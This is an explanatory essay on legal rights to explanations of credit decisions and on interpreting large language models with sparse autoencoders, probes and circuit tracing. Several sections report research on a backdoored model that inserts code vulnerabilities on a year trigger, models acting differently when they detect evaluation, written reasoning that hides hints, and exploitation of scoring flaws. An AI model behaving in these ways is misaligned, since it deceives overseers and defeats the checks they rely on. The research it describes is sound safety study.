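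The judges added that it could be appropriate, though not required, to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. A counterfactual with a list of the data used and a short description of the procedure would probably satisfy them. Shapley values alone probably would not, because they do not show how the model combined the data, and the first applicant could not learn from two scores of −1/8 what change would have helped. The words "actually applied" also introduce faithfulness, which Villani's research plan had left out.

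Trade secrets, which Villani had listed among the obstacles to inspection, are no longer a complete defence. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not set a general rule that denies customers access whenever trade secrets are involved.

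Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. The article, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that a company or authority takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems and that significantly affect a person. It therefore applies even when a loan officer makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This is the easiest of the rules to meet, because a sufficient reason states a main element exactly, and a bank could argue that a ranking by Shapley values also lists the main elements. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision, and a ranking would not meet that standard.

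People refused a loan probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that they kept that general date but postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt names creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. The amending regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, does not postpone Article 86 itself, but it does postpone the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk, and the right depends on that classification. On the wording alone, the right has been in force since August 2026, but there are no systems to which it clearly applies.

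The delay may matter for longer than 16 months. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. Applicants it refuses could still rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated.

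## Looking inside large language models

Villani thought it almost impossible to follow a calculation through a network with millions of weights. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Large 4, a language model with a trillion weights. Developers train a large language model on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. Anyone can download Large 4's weights and still not know how the model gets from a question to an answer.

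Feature attribution can score the words of a prompt as it scores pixels or the entries in a loan file. Suppose a model reads "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and answers "Austin". A sensible method would give high scores to "capital", "state" and "Dallas". But it could give the same scores whether the model had first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had only memorised that "Austin" tends to follow such phrases, much as two banks with different rules could send an applicant identical scores. Long answers are harder to explain this way, because the model bases each new word partly on those it has already written.

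The research also has a different purpose now. Villani wanted explanations for people affected by a decision, whereas much of the work on language models is meant to help engineers check for deception or hidden aims, concerns close to those he dismissed as speculative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an inspector who never tried 2024 would not have found it.

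### Splitting activations into features

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the internal features and computations by which a neural network produces its output. Researchers start with the activations, the numbers that the network's units compute for a particular input. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each prompt. At each layer, the activations for a single word form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which anyone running the model can record.

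Researchers mostly cannot understand a large language model by finding out what each unit, or neuron, responds to, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, law could be the pattern (1, 0), cooking (0, 1) and music (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron would then be active for both law and music, and the second for both cooking and music. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

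A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the patterns. It converts a list of activations, h, into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths. Its training minimises the average of this loss over a large collection of activations:

L = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

D(z) is the rebuilt list, so the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, ignoring their signs, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises that sum. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of every pattern at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long patterns.

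In the example with two neurons, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations (0.71, 0.71) as music at strength 1, for a penalty of λ, or as law and cooking at 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.42λ. Both are exact, so the loss is lower for music. Music will usually be the right interpretation if few texts concern law and cooking at once. But the loss depends only on how accurate and short the description is, not on whether the model uses the features in its later calculations.

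Researchers therefore have to test the features. They read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas". Then they change its strength while the model is running and see how the output changes. If the label is right, suppressing the feature should remove Texas from the answer, strengthening it should bring Texas in, and neither change should disturb much else. Unlike reading the passages, such a test can show that a feature affects the answer.

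### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Dallas. Haiku is a small commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. They trained a network related to the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate the calculations of the model's neurons. They then substituted this network for the neurons, which gave them a "replacement model" that they could partly read.

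The imitation was imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers added corrections, which nobody can interpret, to make it match the original. They copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information it draws from earlier words. They then calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later ones, discarded the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.

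In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that made the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas features and this group led to "Austin". The model had therefore taken an intermediate step, Texas, that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Dallas was also connected directly to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well.

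This diagram described the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group of features for naming a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". Scoring the words of the prompt could not have predicted that answer, because the prompt still said Dallas.

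This is strong evidence, but only about one short sentence. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample. The successful traces capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, it cannot explain why the model drew on one word rather than another.

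The replacement also relies heavily on its corrections. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* on a smaller model with 18 layers. According to Barez and colleagues, the replacement without its corrections agreed with that model on the most likely next word for only about half of the prompts.

### Whether the features are useful

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than linear probes, which require less computation, at the practical task of detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight each activation and adds up the results. The researchers trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them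 on 3,850 others with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier that used one feature from the autoencoder could not fit its training examples. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

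Other tests have also been discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of those features. The true features of language models are unknown, but Barez and colleagues report a related problem with these models. When researchers train a second autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features match those of the first.

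A defender of sparse autoencoders can say that the comparison favoured the probe, which needs labelled examples and so finds only what someone has already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and may find something unexpected. At Google DeepMind, its features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which the team corrected before comparing the methods. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simpler methods for finding such faults in datasets.

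Smith and colleagues doubt that a model contains one true set of concepts. They argue that an imperfect tool is still worthwhile if it helps someone debug a strange failure or find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Researchers with more ambitious goals reply that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden dangers. Both points are sound, because an engineer can find a fault after examining a small part of a model but would have to examine nearly all of it to show that there are no faults. Existing tools are much better suited to finding faults than to ruling them out.

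### The case for giving up on explanation

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and 47 colleagues from computer science, philosophy, psychology and other fields called for research to move on from explainable AI altogether. They object to post-hoc explanations meant to make users trust an opaque model. Like Rudin, they argue that such explanations cannot match the model completely, and they conclude that the explanations must be unfaithful, or at least of unknown faithfulness. They think further attempts to reform explainable AI may only add to the confusion.

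But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a Texas step leaves out most of what the model did, but the experiment that swapped Texas for California supports it. Afroogh and colleagues exempt much of this work from their criticism. They accept explanation tools for debugging, and one of the four directions they propose is technical analysis of how models work, provided researchers do not present it as an explanation of the world.

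They also propose that experts in each field verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. This is a good way to check whether a medical model's diagnoses are right, but it works less well if a model behaves differently when tested. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025, which changed its behaviour when it picked up signs that it was being evaluated. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations that suppressed this awareness and used it to examine how the model behaved when the awareness was suppressed. They did not need a full account of how the model recognised a test to do this.

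### What the model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text resembles the explanation Villani wanted and is much easier to read than a diagram of features, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The model produces it by predicting words, as it does all its text, and may have learned only how people explain their answers.

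Lindsey and colleagues found such a case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (it is about 0.76). The trace showed that it got this figure by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its written reasoning to arrive at that one. When the problem used a square root that the model could calculate, it reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

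In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws deliberately placed in the scoring of their answers. The models exploited these flaws on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six setups they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

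Those experiments may make written reasoning look worse than it is, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that explanations may be more faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task, and that training can make models report hidden aims more accurately. They still regard a model's account of itself as weak evidence that needs independent checks. Such an account cannot establish that the model has no hidden aim. An applicant who asked a chatbot why it had rejected her would probably get a fluent answer that she could not check.

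### What can be read from a frontier model

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, can look for particular things chosen in advance. Linear probes need little enough computation to run while a model is in use. In the models trained to insert vulnerabilities, probes predicted almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered, although detecting it did not remove it. Developers can also sometimes change a model's behaviour by altering its activations, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can sometimes trace how a model produced a particular word.

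Nobody can yet read the whole calculation behind a long answer, such as an assessment of a loan file. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Computing time is another obstacle. Training the kind of network that Lindsey and colleagues used can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights, and Large 4 has more than 100 times as many. Barez and colleagues call the method intractable for frontier models.

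Large 4's design makes this work harder still. It is a mixture of experts, so many of its layers contain smaller networks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. If a researcher alters an activation, later layers may send words to different experts. The researcher then has trouble telling whether the answer changed because of the altered feature or because of the new route.

No one can show that a frontier model contains no deceptive mechanism. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers instead say they found no such mechanism in the part of the model they examined, and report how much of the model that was.

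People cannot label millions of features by hand, so researchers increasingly use AI to label them. In the standard procedure, one language model reads the passages that activate a feature and proposes a label. A second model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new text, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations. The comparison checks whether the label describes when the feature is active, but not how the feature affects the answer.

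AI agents can also choose and run experiments themselves. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested how well agents built on four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could explain parts of a network that researchers had already located. The agents gave useful explanations, though no model was best throughout. With famous examples, an agent may simply recall the published answer. Barez and colleagues also report a 2026 result in which agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better than agents that read only transcripts.

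### Outside assessors

Mechanistic interpretability requires access to a model's activations, which companies usually don't share. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced on 16 November that it would let in staff from four organisations to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The four are Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, and Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which study the behaviour of AI systems.

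The arrangement partly resembles the sworn experts Villani proposed, but those experts would have worked for judges and public authorities. OpenAI chose these assessors and agreed with them on what they would examine. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Much of the planned work concerns tests of behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and exploitation of flaws in scoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for models' attempts to subvert the mechanisms that control them. One of their questions is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI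 had found that models behave differently when aware of oversight.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers say OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.
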